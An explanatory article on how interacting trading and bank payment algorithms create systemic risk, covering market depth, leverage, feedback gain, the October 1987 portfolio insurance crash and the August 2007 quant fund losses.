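# How interacting trading and payment algorithms can produce systemic risk

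## How automated markets and payment systems work

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to set the timing, price and size of orders in financial markets. Banks use related programs to hold outgoing payments in a queue and release them as money comes in or as deadlines approach. Each program follows a rule that makes sense for the firm that runs it. A fund sells when its losses reach a limit, a dealer withdraws its prices when the market moves too fast, and a bank delays a payment until it has the cash. Trouble can arise when many such programs run at once, because each firm's actions change the prices or the cash that other firms' programs respond to.

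Systemic risk is the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system stops other parts from working. Emergent behaviour is an outcome that arises from the interaction of many programs, none of which was designed to produce it. A crash that results from the interaction of a dozen prudent selling rules is emergent. It is systemic only if it spreads, for instance if companies can no longer raise money or banks can no longer make payments. Many sharp price moves do not spread this way.

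### The order book and the market maker

Most shares and futures trade through an order book, the list of waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Shares that buyers offer to take | Price | Shares that sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| | $100.05 | 800 |
| | $100.02 | 500 |
| | $100.01 | 300 |
| 300 | $99.99 | |
| 500 | $99.98 | |
| 700 | $99.95 | |
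| 1,000 | $99.80 | |

The best price for a buyer is $100.01 and the best for a seller is $99.99. The two-cent gap is the bid-ask spread, the cost of buying a share and immediately selling it. Researchers usually divide the spread by the midpoint, here $100, which gives 0.02%, or two basis points (a basis point is 0.01%).

Suppose a fund sends an order to sell 1,000 shares at whatever prices the book offers. The order takes the 300 at $99.99, the 500 at $99.98 and 200 of the 700 at $99.95. The fund receives an average of $99.977 a share, and the best remaining offer to buy is four cents lower than before. If the owner of the 500-share offer had canceled it a moment before the order arrived, the same sale would have used up every offer down to $99.95 and left $99.80 as the best offer to buy, a drop of 19 cents. The price would have fallen further because the market had less depth, which is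 the amount traders can sell or buy before the price moves by a given step. In an electronic market, depth can change within thousandths of a second.

Liquidity is the ability to trade quickly at little cost. Traders supply it by posting offers and demand it by accepting offers already posted. Much of the supply comes from market makers, firms that continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference, called the spread. A market maker that buys at $99.99 and sells at $100.01 makes two cents a share. It risks losing money when it trades with someone who knows more than it does. If news makes the share worth $99.90, and a fast trader sells to the market maker at $99.99 before it can cancel its offer, it loses nine cents, as much as it earns by buying and selling four and a half shares. Economists call this cost adverse selection, and *Don't blame HFT*, an article on the trade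 site Risk.net, points out that the spread must at least cover it. A sensible market maker therefore widens its spread or cancels its offers when prices begin to jump, and much of the liquidity in electronic markets comes from firms with no obligation to keep posting offers.

Many market makers today are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly. Other high-frequency traders profit by accepting offers that their owners were too slow to cancel.

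### Leverage and margin

Leverage means borrowing to hold a position larger than one's own capital. The lender requires the trader to keep collateral, called margin. If the margin runs short, the trader or the lender reduces or closes the position.

A fund that holds $100m of shares, bought with $20m of its own money and $80m of borrowed money, has a leverage of five. Suppose its lender requires the fund's own capital to be at least 20% of the holding. If the shares fall 1%, the holding is worth $99m and the debt is still $80m, so the fund's capital shrinks to $19m. That supports a holding of only $95m, so the fund must sell $4m of shares. With a leverage of ten and a 10% requirement, the same fall would force a sale of $9m. In general, a fund that starts at its limit with leverage L must sell about L − 1 per cent of its holding for each 1% fall, while an investor who hasn't borrowed doesn't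 have to sell any.

The lender can also force a sale when prices have not moved. If it raises the requirement from 20% to 25%, the original $20m supports only $80m of shares, so the fund must sell $20m worth.

### Payments between banks

In payments, liquidity instead means the money a bank has available to pay with. Large payments between banks mostly run through real-time gross settlement (RTGS) systems, where banks settle each payment individually and irrevocably in central-bank money, the balances they hold at the central bank. When a customer of Bank A pays $100m to a customer of Bank B, Bank A sends an instruction to the system. If Bank A's account holds enough money, the payment settles immediately; otherwise, it waits or fails.

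The alternative is netting. If A owes B $100m and B owes A $90m, the two can wait until evening and move only the $10m difference. Until then, however, each bank is in effect lending to the other, and if one fails at noon, the other is left with a loss. Gross settlement removes this credit risk but can require relatively large amounts of ready money, according to *Liquidity saving in real-time gross settlement systems*. Banks need this money because their outgoing payments rarely match their incoming ones hour by hour. According to *Intraday Liquidity Around the World*, these needs are usually much larger than the net sums that banks owe over the day, especially in times of stress.

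Banks cover most of the gap between their payments and their own funds with money they receive from other banks. Suppose A owes B $100m, B owes C $100m and C owes A $100m. If A has $100m and pays B, B can use that money to pay C, and C can use it to pay A. The same $100m settles $300m of payments and returns to A. If A holds on to its money and B and C have no other funds, none of the payments settle. A bank that pays late can fund its payments with money from banks that pay early. *Settlement bank behaviour and throughput rules*, a Bank of England paper that models these choices, argues that banks which deal with each other every day will recycle money to some degree but probably not fully, because they have imperfect information and compete with one another.

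### Risk from outside and risk from within

Banks and funds usually measure risk by estimating from past prices how much they could lose on a bad day. Danielsson and Shin (2002), in *Endogenous Risk*, objected that this treats the market as something its participants don't affect. They distinguished exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the system, from endogenous risk, which comes from shocks that the system's own participants generate and amplify. A roulette player faces exogenous risk because no bet alters the spin, while a poker player faces endogenous risk. Endogenous risk requires both that people react to their surroundings and that their reactions change those surroundings.

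Their example is the Millennium Bridge in London, which swayed so violently on its opening day in June 2000 that it had to close for more than 18 months. If a thousand people walk across a bridge independently, the chance that they all fall into step is close to zero. But when a gust moves the deck, everyone shifts their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. That shared shift pushes the deck further and makes the next correction larger, so the sway can keep growing long after the gust has ended.

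In finance, a rule meant to keep each firm safe may lead many firms to make the same correction. British life insurers had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices. The authorities suspended this test for several weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and when shares fell again in the summer of 2002, the regulator relaxed it to prevent forced sales. Selling shares to pass the test was prudent for any single insurer, but if all of them had sold, they would have helped cause the fall they were being tested against.

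### The feedback gain

Simple arithmetic shows how strong such a loop can become. Suppose that a 1% fall in price triggers k dollars of sales, counted over all firms, and that D dollars of sales move the price down by 1%. The first 1% then causes a further fall of

g = k / D

per cent. This number is the feedback gain. An outside shock of s per cent leads to sales that push the price down another gs, the second fall leads to sales worth g²s, and so on. Call the total fall T. It consists of the first shock plus whatever the sales add, and the sales depend on the total fall, so T = s + gT. If g is below 1, this gives

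T = s + gs + g²s + … = s / (1 − g).

Now let ten firms each follow a rule under which they sell $100m of shares for every 1% fall. Together they sell $1bn, so k is $1bn. The outcome of a 1% shock depends on the depth of the market:

| Sales that move the price 1% (D) | Gain of the ten firms | Total fall with ten firms | Total fall with one firm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 0.5 | 2% | 1.05% |
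| $1.25bn | 0.8 | 5% | 1.09% |
| $1bn | 1.0 | no limit | 1.11% |

At the start, with D at $2bn, each firm alone has a gain of 0.05. A firm that tested its rule in isolation would find that the rule turns a 1% fall into a 1.05% fall, a negligible difference. Danielsson and Shin likewise argue that a trader who is small relative to the market, or a market in which active traders hold diverse positions, produces little or no feedback. The ten firms get into difficulty because their rules are alike, and none of them can calculate the combined gain from its own books.

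The damage also rises faster at higher gains. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.8 adds three percentage points to the fall, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds five more. The bridge behaved similarly. Danielsson and Shin report that in tests after the closure, its movement grew only slightly as the number of people rose to 156, but grew much faster when ten more came on.

The price falls without limit only in the formula. In real markets, sellers run out of shares, an exchange may halt trading, and, most importantly, somebody usually finds the price attractive. Purchases are subtracted from sales, so if other investors buy $300m of shares for each 1% fall, net sales drop to $700m, and the shock stops at about 3.3% even with a D of $1bn. The formula also holds k and D constant, but they usually change as the price falls. Lenders raise margin requirements, which increases k, and market makers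 cancel offers, which reduces D.

A gain that rises with the size of the fall leaves small shocks small but turns some larger ones into crashes, whereas a constant gain would multiply every shock by the same factor. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2012) reach a related result in *Endogenous extreme events and the dual role of prices*. They find that when firms follow risk-sensitive rules and revalue their holdings at current prices, extreme outcomes can become far more common than a normal distribution implies, even if the outside shocks follow that distribution exactly.

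### Waiting and withdrawing

The formula describes firms that respond to a fall that has already happened. A crisis can also begin because of what firms expect each other to do. Danielsson's lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reduce a firm's decision at the onset of a crisis to two options, staying or running, where running means selling, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. Running is the right choice if the crisis comes; otherwise the firm should stay. Whether the crisis comes depends largely on how many other firms run, so each firm has to guess what the majority will do and do it before them.

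A firm may do well to leave even if it thinks a crisis is very unlikely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that leaving costs the firm $1m in fees and lost business if no crisis arrives, while staying through a real one costs $19m. If p is the probability of a crisis, leaving costs (1 − p) × $1m on average and staying costs p × $19m, so leaving is cheaper once p exceeds 5%. If the firm knows that the others have made the same calculation, it has reason to raise its estimate of p.

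Danielsson argues that firms weigh the two errors so differently because they pursue profit on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and survival on the remaining one. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank were the first of the banks that had financed it to act, and they lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura acted later and lost $5.5bn and $2.87bn respectively.

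A market maker is running in this sense when it cancels its offers because others may be about to sell, and so is a bank when it holds back payments because it doubts that money will come in. A payment system can freeze even if no price has moved, whereas in a market, withdrawal directly worsens the spiral of sales. If the market makers in the ten-firm example withdraw half the depth, D falls from $2bn to $1bn and the gain rises from 0.5 to 1, even though no seller has changed its rule.

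### Trading costs in ordinary times

None of this makes automation a mistake. On ordinary days it has made trading cheaper, and the evidence for that is good.

Until 2003, clerks on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange typed in the best buying and selling prices by hand. Between January and May of that year, the exchange replaced the typing with software for one group of stocks at a time, so trading programs temporarily had quicker information about some stocks than others. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used this staggered start as a natural experiment on 1,082 stocks in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, a 2008 working paper published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011. Electronic messages, their proxy for algorithmic activity, rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks. In the fifth with the largest companies, the quoted half-spread narrowed by 0.5 basis points,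 compared with an average half-spread of 5.3 basis points from 2001 to 2005. The quantity on offer at the best prices also shrank, but too little to cancel the gain for most traders. They found no clear effect for smaller companies, perhaps because most of these stocks switched at the very end and left little to compare.

Later findings are broadly similar, with qualifications. In *International Evidence on Algorithmic Trading*, Boehmer, Fong and Wu (2015) studied 42 share markets between 2001 and 2011 and found that algorithmic trading on average improved liquidity and made prices more informative. It also increased short-term volatility, and they could not attribute the increase to prices absorbing news faster.

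What the programs do also matters. In *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading*, Ibikunle, Moews and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on Nasdaq records that identify high-frequency traders, then used it to estimate their activity in 8,314 US stocks from 2010 to 2023. A typical increase (one standard deviation) in liquidity-supplying activity was associated with 28% lower spreads, while the same increase in liquidity-demanding activity was associated with 38% higher spreads. Ibikunle and colleagues caution against reading these figures as sharp causal effects. Spreads widened steeply during the Covid crisis, but the link between liquidity-supplying programs and lower spreads grew stronger, which counts against the idea that fast market makers always withdraw in a crisis.

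Average spreads have fallen since the 1990s, but in some markets episodes of very wide spreads have become more frequent and more severe. *Through stormy seas* (Aliyev, Aquilina and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, uses more than two billion observations of spreads in shares, government bonds and currencies. It finds that the distribution of spreads has become more lopsided in this way in US and Japanese shares and in all the government bond markets studied, but not in currencies or European shares. In shares and currencies, more algorithmic trading was associated with lower average spreads but a more lopsided distribution. In bonds, the study found no significant link between algorithmic trading and lopsidedness. These are correlations and do not show that algorithmic trading caused the lopsidedness. In a simulation set to 2023 conditions, the greater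 lopsidedness cost traders in US shares about $400m a year if 20% of trading volume could not be delayed, and up to $1bn if 30% could not.

The Covid finding and the lopsided spreads are compatible, because a market can function fairly well over a month that includes some very bad minutes. Ibikunle and colleagues use daily measures across a crisis that lasted weeks, while Aliyev and colleagues take snapshots every one or five minutes.

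Heavy trading does not guarantee depth either. Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape* (2026), a broker's report on the third quarter of 2026, put US share volume at a record, nearly 60% above its 2024 level, while displayed depth in the top 500 stocks fell to its lowest of the year. Liquidnet sells help with large orders and so has an interest in that message, but the distinction between volume and depth is sound, because the gain depends on how much the market can absorb at the moment of sale, which a day's turnover does not measure.

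The experiment by Hendershott and colleagues took place in a calm market, so they left open how automated markets behave when prices fall fast. They wrote that programs that supply liquidity might stop doing so in a steep fall, much as Nasdaq's human market makers refused to answer their telephones in the crash of 1987.

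## October 1987: portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a trading rule that pension funds and other large investors used in the 1980s to limit their losses on shares. Funds that followed it were among the heaviest sellers on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6%, its largest one-day fall on record.

### An option built from trades

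A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. A fund that owns shares and a put on them still gains when the shares rise, and can lose only a known amount. With portfolio insurance, a fund imitates the put by selling shares as the price falls and buying them as it rises. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions* (Shiller, 1988) traces the method to Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's 1973 paper on option pricing, which showed how to reproduce an option by trading a share against cash. The economist Hayne Leland described the strategy under its present name in 1980.

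The simplest version, constant-proportion portfolio insurance, sets a floor below which the fund must not fall. It then holds a fixed multiple m of whatever the fund has above that floor:

shares held = m × (value of the fund − floor)

A fund worth 100 with a floor of 80 and a multiplier of 4 has 20 above the floor, so it holds four times that, 80, in shares and the other 20 in cash. If shares fall 5%, its holding drops to 76 and the fund to 96. That leaves 16 above the floor, which lowers the target holding to 64, so the fund must sell 12. A second 5% fall would force it to sell another 9.6. With a multiplier of m, the fund sells m − 1 per cent of its holding for each 1% fall, here 3%. A fund with a leverage of four would have to sell the same percentage to stay within its lender's leverage limit, although the insured fund has borrowed nothing.

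The rule works only if the fund can sell in small steps, near the last price. If shares drop by more than 25% before it can trade, this fund loses more than 20 and falls below its floor. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that the crash undermined two conditions that every such program depended on, low trading costs and continuous prices. He found that most programs still kept clients above their minimum returns, but many performed worse than expected.

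The fullest account of the crash is the report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), known as the Brady Report after its chairman, Nicholas Brady. Sources told the Task Force that between $60bn and $90bn of shares were under portfolio insurance in October 1987, after more than fourfold growth that year. A typical program called for selling over 20% of a portfolio after a 10% market decline. Pension funds that bought the service had usually put more money into shares, because they expected to be able to sell quickly if prices fell sharply.

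### How selling moved from Chicago to New York

Most portfolio insurers sold index futures instead of shares. These were contracts whose value followed the S&P 500 share index, and they traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Placing one futures order was faster and cheaper than selling hundreds of different shares, and several firms that ran insurance programs had no authority to trade their clients' shares.

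Index arbitrage spread the selling from the futures market to the New York Stock Exchange. If the shares in the index are worth 300 and portfolio insurers' sales push the future down to 297, an arbitrageur can buy the future, sell the shares and keep the difference of 3, ignoring interest and dividends. These trades push the future up and the shares down until the gap closes. The arbitrageur does not need to believe that shares are overpriced. Around midday on Wednesday 14 October, portfolio insurers sold futures, arbitrageurs sold $300m of shares within an hour (almost a quarter of the exchange's volume), and the Dow fell 45 points.

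### 14 to 20 October

The decline began that Wednesday with two pieces of news. The US trade deficit was about $1.5bn higher than expected, which pushed up interest rates, and members of a congressional committee moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers, which hurt the shares of takeover candidates. The insurers' sales then grew as the market fell. The last column below shows their share of futures sales, excluding sales by the exchange's market makers and sales the Task Force could not attribute to a type of trader.

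| Day | Change in the Dow, points | Insurers' futures sales | Insurers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 14 October | −95 | $0.5bn | 14% |
| Thursday 15 October | −57 | $1.0bn | 19% |
| Friday 16 October | −108 | $2.1bn | 26% |
| Monday 19 October | −508 | $4.0bn | 43% |
| Tuesday 20 October | +102 | $2.8bn | 38% |

By Friday night the market had fallen about 10%, and the programs had called for at least $12bn of sales, but the insurers had made less than $4bn. One client learned over the weekend that its program required it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, and the Brady Report blames some of them for selling first in the hope of buying back at lower prices. But its tables show that on Monday, the worst day, the group it calls trading-oriented investors sold $2.6bn of futures and bought $4.5bn, far more than their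 net sales of shares. These daily totals don't show whether they sold in the morning and bought in the afternoon.

On Monday, futures opened sharply lower, but 187 New York stocks did not open on time because sell orders overwhelmed the specialists, the dealers responsible for making a market in each stock. The published index still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so futures misleadingly appeared far cheaper than shares. Arbitrageurs placed orders to sell shares, received much lower prices than they expected, and from about 10:50 rushed to buy futures to complete their trades. Their buying produced an hour's rally. The *Final Report* (1988) of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry attributes similar distortions at several points over the two days to trading delays and late price reports.

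The rally ended when the insurers' selling picked up again at 11:40. Over the next two hours and twenty minutes they sold about $1.3bn of futures and $900m of shares. One institution had stopped relying on futures alone and sold 13 baskets of shares during the day, each worth just under $100m. After 2:00 the exchange's automated order system ran so late that many arbitrageurs stopped using it. Without their purchases, futures prices fell still further below share prices, and the large gap frightened off people who might have bought shares. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last hour and a quarter. S&P 500 futures ended the day down 29%.

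On Tuesday the trouble nearly became systemic. Rumors spread that clearinghouses, which guarantee trades on an exchange, might fail, and two New York investment banks waited until late afternoon for about $1.5bn that the Chicago exchange's clearinghouse owed them. The Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with money, and no clearinghouse or large firm defaulted. Futures still fell 27% between 10:00 and 12:15, to a level equivalent to a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself stood just above 1,700.

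The Chicago exchange then suspended trading for 50 minutes, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When futures reopened and the insurers resumed selling, the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. This episode is the closest thing to an experiment in the record, and it supports the view that selling in futures was driving down share prices. The evidence is imperfect because many New York stocks had also stopped trading and companies were announcing share buybacks. The episode also strengthened the case for coordinated trading halts, which the Task Force recommended and exchanges later adopted.

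### When buyers mistake a hedge for news

Leland and Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, put portfolio insurers' sales on 19 October at 0.2% of the value of all US shares. They asked how the sale of one share in 500 could bring prices down by 20%.

*Market Liquidity, Hedging and Crashes* (Gennotte and Leland, 1990) models a market in which the effect of selling depends on what buyers believe about the sellers. Some investors have information about companies' prospects, some know why others are trading, and many see only the price. Those who see only the price treat a fall as a sign that somebody has bad news. If, to use an invented figure, they attribute 80% of any fall to news, a 1% drop lowers their estimate of a share's worth by 0.8%, so the share looks only 0.2% cheap to them. An investor who knew that an insurance program had caused the drop would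 see the full 1% discount and might buy five times as much. If most investors see only the price, the market has a fifth of the depth it would have if they knew the cause, and a fifth of the hedging is enough to bring the feedback gain to 1.

The model also explains why the price can jump. Krause's lecture slides, *Hedging and market crashes*, present a simple version of demand in which informed investors want more shares as the price falls, while uninformed investors hedge. If the hedging outweighs the buying over some range of prices, total demand shrinks as the price falls through that range. Demand can then match the supply of shares at either a high price or a much lower one. A small piece of bad news can make the high price unsustainable, and the market drops straight to the low one.

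Announcing the hedging in advance reduces its effect on prices, because buyers don't mistake the sales for a sign that the sellers have bad news, and they have time to raise money. Portfolio insurance was well known in 1987, and traders had discussed whether it could cause a meltdown, but nobody published the size and timing of the orders. A few professionals could estimate them and sell ahead, while most potential buyers saw only that prices were collapsing. An announcement helps if it reaches enough people who are willing to buy.

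### How much of the fall it explains

In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023) tried to measure the effect of the portfolio insurers' sales directly. The insurers sold $13.75bn of futures and shares from 15 to 20 October, or 0.63% of the market, and the market fell 32%. On the conventional view, selling 1% of a market's shares lowers the price by about 1%, so these sales should have lowered prices by only about 0.63%.

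Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that this comparison uses the wrong clock. Trading in the whole market moves so much faster than trading in a typical stock that one day of it corresponds to about 225 days for the stock. Selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is therefore like selling 5% of a stock's volume every day for 225 days. Their formula is

fall = 1 − exp[−0.0005 × (V / $40m)^(1/3) × (σ / 2%)^(4/3) × q]

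where V is daily trading in 2005 dollars, σ is the usual daily price movement (its standard deviation) and q is the amount sold, as a percentage of a day's trading. For a stock that trades $40m a day and typically moves 2%, selling 1% of a day's volume lowers the price by 0.05%. In 1987 V was about $31.7bn, σ was 1.35% and q was 67. The three factors come to roughly 9.3, 0.59 and 67, and the predicted fall is about 17%. Measuring volume and volatility over longer periods before the crash brings it down to as little as 12%.

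That would make the insurers directly responsible for between a third and a half of the decline. The estimate is rough. Kyle and Obizhaeva fitted the formula to trades in individual US stocks from 2001 to 2005, and for the crash of 1929 it predicts a fall of 46%, when the actual fall was 25%. Kyle had also served on the staff of the Brady Task Force. Even so, the calculation refutes the claim that the sales were a hundred times too small to matter, unless there is reason to think that the whole market absorbs sales as easily as the conventional view assumes.

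Evidence from abroad also weighs against a large role for portfolio insurance. Roll (1988), in *The International Crash of October 1987*, found that 19 of 23 national markets lost more than 20% that month. Most had little portfolio insurance, yet the US decline was the fifth smallest in local currency. On 19 October, the steep falls started in Asian markets other than Japan, not in the US. These findings are hard to reconcile with the argument of Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, that only portfolio insurance can plausibly explain the order and size of events.

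The usual reply is that other markets were following New York, where prices had already dropped 10% by Friday. *Investor Behavior in the October 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Shiller, Kon-Ya and Tsutsui, 1988) surveyed Japanese institutions and found that the fall in US prices was foremost in their minds. But Japan was the last region to fall in Roll's sequence, so its investors' answers are the least useful evidence of what started the decline elsewhere. And if foreign markets could fall more than 20% in reaction to New York, investors didn't need an insurance program to sell in a panic.

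Shiller reached a similar view from his survey of US investors just after the crash. About a third of the individuals and half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about 1929 in the days before the crash. None of the 605 individuals, and only three of the 284 institutions, named the takeover tax bill as important to them that Monday. He concluded that the immediate cause was that investors already primed to expect a crash reacted to falling prices. He also doubted that the programs had changed much, since investors had long sold into declines. In his survey, 10.2% of institutions had a policy of selling to stop losses, while only 5.5% used portfolio insurance.

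Those percentages count institutions, however, not the size of their trades, and three portfolio insurers sold $2.8bn of futures on Monday alone. Shiller's finding about motives is also compatible with the Task Force's account. Investors who sold in response to falling prices were responding partly to falls that the insurers had caused, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

The recovery gives another rough check, since prices that fall only because of forced selling should recover once the selling ends. The Dow fell from about 2,507 to 1,738 and then settled between 1,900 and 2,000, so between a fifth and a third of the loss was temporary. The rest may reflect a justified reassessment of expensive shares, although in Gennotte and Leland's model a price can also stay low because investors mistake the fall for a sign of bad news.

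Portfolio insurance therefore accounts for at most about a third to a half of the decline, on the available evidence, and the lower end is safer. It contributed little on the first Wednesday, when the trade figures and the tax bill are enough to explain the fall. It contributed most on Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, when portfolio insurers kept selling futures after most of the arbitrageurs who normally bought from them had left the market.

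## August 2007: quantitative funds sell the same shares

In the second week of August 2007, several of the most consistently profitable hedge funds in the United States suffered the worst losses in their history. Press reports put the losses at between 5% and 30% for the month to date. Nearly all of them were quantitative funds, which use computer models to choose and trade hundreds of shares at once. These funds had built their portfolios so that the direction of the market would not matter, and unlike the portfolio insurers of 1987, they had no rule that required them to sell when the market fell.

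### Buying losers and selling winners

A market-neutral fund owns some shares and sells an equal value of others short, meaning it borrows them, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. If it owns $100m of shares and is short another $100m, and every share falls 2%, it loses $2m on the first group and gains $2m on the second. It makes money only if the shares it owns do better than those it has shorted.

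Because hedge funds keep their trades secret, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind on several thousand US shares. Each day the imaginary fund buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better. The position in share i is

position = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on share i − yesterday's average return)

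where N is the number of shares. Suppose four shares moved by +4%, +2%, +1% and −3%, an average of +1%. They deviated from the average by +3, +1, 0 and −4 points, so for every $4 the fund spends on the fourth share, it shorts $3 of the first and $1 of the second.

A share that falls more than the others has often fallen because somebody was in a hurry to sell. A fund that buys it supplies liquidity, as a market maker does, and profits if the price recovers but loses if the seller has more to sell and the price keeps falling. Khandani and Lo chose this strategy because its losses are a good indicator of large liquidations.

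The strategy was also becoming less profitable. Before trading costs, the simulated version earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into trading on the same small price reversals and technology got faster. Funds that wanted to keep up their returns had to borrow more. Khandani and Lo calculated that matching the strategy's 1998 return in 2006 would have required leverage of almost eight to one. This ratio counts both shares owned and shares shorted, so at eight to one, $25m of capital supports $100m of each. Their "unleveraged" fund holds the same positions with $100m of capital, so leverage of eight to one multiplies its gains and losses per dollar of capital by four.

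Funds that built their models separately still tended to choose the same shares. They searched the same historical data and found the same patterns, such as cheap shares outperforming expensive ones. Many also used commercial risk software from the same few suppliers, which steered them toward similar portfolios. The overlap grew with newer funds that mostly owned shares but also shorted some, because managers were likely to short the same shares for the same reasons.

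### The week of 6 August

The simulated strategy lost money for three days and then recovered most of it in one.

| Day | Return without leverage | Return at eight to one |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three losses add up to 6.85% before leverage. In 2006 the strategy's daily return had a standard deviation of 0.52%, which makes the three-day loss a 7.6-standard-deviation event. With eight-to-one leverage, a fund would have lost a little over a quarter of its capital by Thursday evening.

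Friday's rebound helped only the funds that still held their positions. A fund that started Tuesday with $25m and kept its leverage at eight to one would have had about $18.7m on Thursday night and $23.2m on Friday. If it had halved its leverage on Thursday night to protect itself, it would have ended with $20.9m, and its loss over the four days would have been more than twice as large.

The S&P 500 rose on Tuesday and Wednesday. A fund that closes a market-neutral portfolio sells the shares it owns and buys back an equal value of the shares it has shorted. This pushes the first group down and the second up, and the two movements offset each other in an index that contains both. On Thursday, however, the index fell 2.95%. Khandani and Lo suspect that funds which mostly owned shares were by then cutting their risk too. But the bank BNP Paribas had also just stopped withdrawals from three mortgage-related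 funds, and newspapers blamed the fall partly on that.

### How one sale could have spread

Khandani and Lo's explanation, which they call the unwind hypothesis, starts with the losses many investment firms made on US mortgages and other credit in July 2007. Firms usually take several business days after the end of a month to value their holdings, so some managers may not have seen how much they had lost until early August. A firm that needed cash, or whose lenders wanted more margin, would have found mortgage securities hard to sell. But if it also ran a market-neutral share portfolio, it could have sold that within days.

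The first firm's trades would have pushed down the shares it owned and pushed up those it had shorted. Every fund with similar positions would then have lost money, roughly in proportion to the overlap. With leverage of eight to one, a loss equal to 1% of the value of the shares on one side reduces a fund's capital by 4%. To keep its leverage from rising, the fund must cut its positions by about 4%, selling and buying back the same shares as the first firm. Khandani and Lo think that many funds cut their positions after Wednesday's close, some because lenders or internal limits required it and others by choice, and that this caused Thursday's losses. By Friday the selling was mostly over, and traders with money to spare bought the shares that had become cheap.

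The simulated losses fit this account because they were especially heavy in several groups of medium-sized companies, exceeding 9% over the three days in one of them. These strategies work best with such shares, because larger companies' shares offer little profit and smaller companies' shares are too hard to trade in quantity. The simulated strategy then regained about 86% of its three-day loss on Friday alone, which also points to forced trading, since bad news about the companies should have had a more lasting effect.

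Under this hypothesis, the funds could have lost money even if their models weren't wrong about the shares. Khandani and Lo imagine funds that follow an arbitrary rule of buying companies with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. If funds invest enough money this way and one large fund liquidates quickly, all the others lose money.

The same simulated strategy showed no distress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management came close to collapse. Khandani and Lo suggest this was because fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in 1998, less money followed market-neutral strategies, and the funds using those strategies probably borrowed less. By 2007 trouble in the mortgage market could spread to an apparently unrelated group of shares because the same firms held both. That connection worried Khandani and Lo more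 than the losses, which investors in the funds mostly bore.

### What the trading records can and cannot show

The 2007 paper used daily share prices, the simulation and a database to which hedge funds report voluntarily. Khandani and Lo (2008) published a second paper with the same main title, *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, which added records of about 805 million trades in S&P 1500 shares between July and September 2007. These public records give the price, size and time of each trade, but not who made it.

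Khandani and Lo first looked for heavy trading in the shares that quantitative funds were most likely to hold. They ranked companies on five common measures, including book value relative to share price and recent price gains, and checked whether shares at the top and bottom of each ranking were traded unusually heavily. In early August the rankings explained more than 10% of the variation in turnover between shares, up from no more than 5% at any time before July.

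Their estimates of price impact also imply that a trade of any given size moved the price about 50% more on 26 July than on 2 July, a large loss of market depth in under four weeks. They calculated that a $5,000 trade on 26 July had the same effect as a $353,000 trade on 2 July, but this comparison overstates the change because their formula makes price impact grow only with the logarithm of the trade's size.

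Khandani and Lo again had to use a simulation to study the market makers. Their simulated market maker bought the shares that had fallen most over the previous five minutes and shorted those that had risen most. The strategy made steady profits in July but lost money from 6 to 13 August. On 8 August, positions held for five minutes lost 0.19% on average, and positions held for an hour lost 0.62%. Prices kept moving in the same direction when they would normally have reversed.

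Khandani and Lo infer that real market makers, probably including high-frequency hedge funds with no duty to keep trading, began trading less on 8 August. Heavier selling could have produced the same pattern, but on most of the five measures, trading in the extreme shares was not much heavier on 8 and 9 August than earlier in the week. The losses were far larger, so a withdrawal of buyers is plausible.

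The second paper also revised the timeline. It suggests that funds were already reducing these positions in July and continued until the end of the year, with a burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on Monday 6 August, a day before the losses described in the first paper began. The trade data support fairly directly that trading was unusually heavy in the shares quantitative funds favored, and that each trade moved prices more. The rest of the account is inference because no fund published full records. Nobody outside the firms can confirm that the first seller needed cash, that mortgage losses were the reason, or that a single firm started the selling. Khandani and Lo acknowledge that several managers might have decided to reduce their leverage at about the same time.

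In 2007, Khandani and Lo wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. A year later, they doubted that even the funds involved had understood the wider situation they were trading in.

### Why the risk models missed it

David Viniar, then Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If returns followed a normal distribution with a constant standard deviation, nobody would ever see even one such day. Khandani and Lo conclude that the models were using the wrong distribution or an outdated standard deviation.

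A typical model estimated a portfolio's risk from past prices, a practice that Danielsson and Shin had criticized in 2002. Two funds could hold identical portfolios, one in a market where nobody else holds those positions and the other in a market where a hundred funds do. If neither market has yet had a forced sale, past prices could look the same, and the model would assign both funds the same risk. But in the crowded market, a loss could make a hundred funds sell the same shares at once. As with the ten firms in the earlier example, none of them could calculate the combined effect from its own books.

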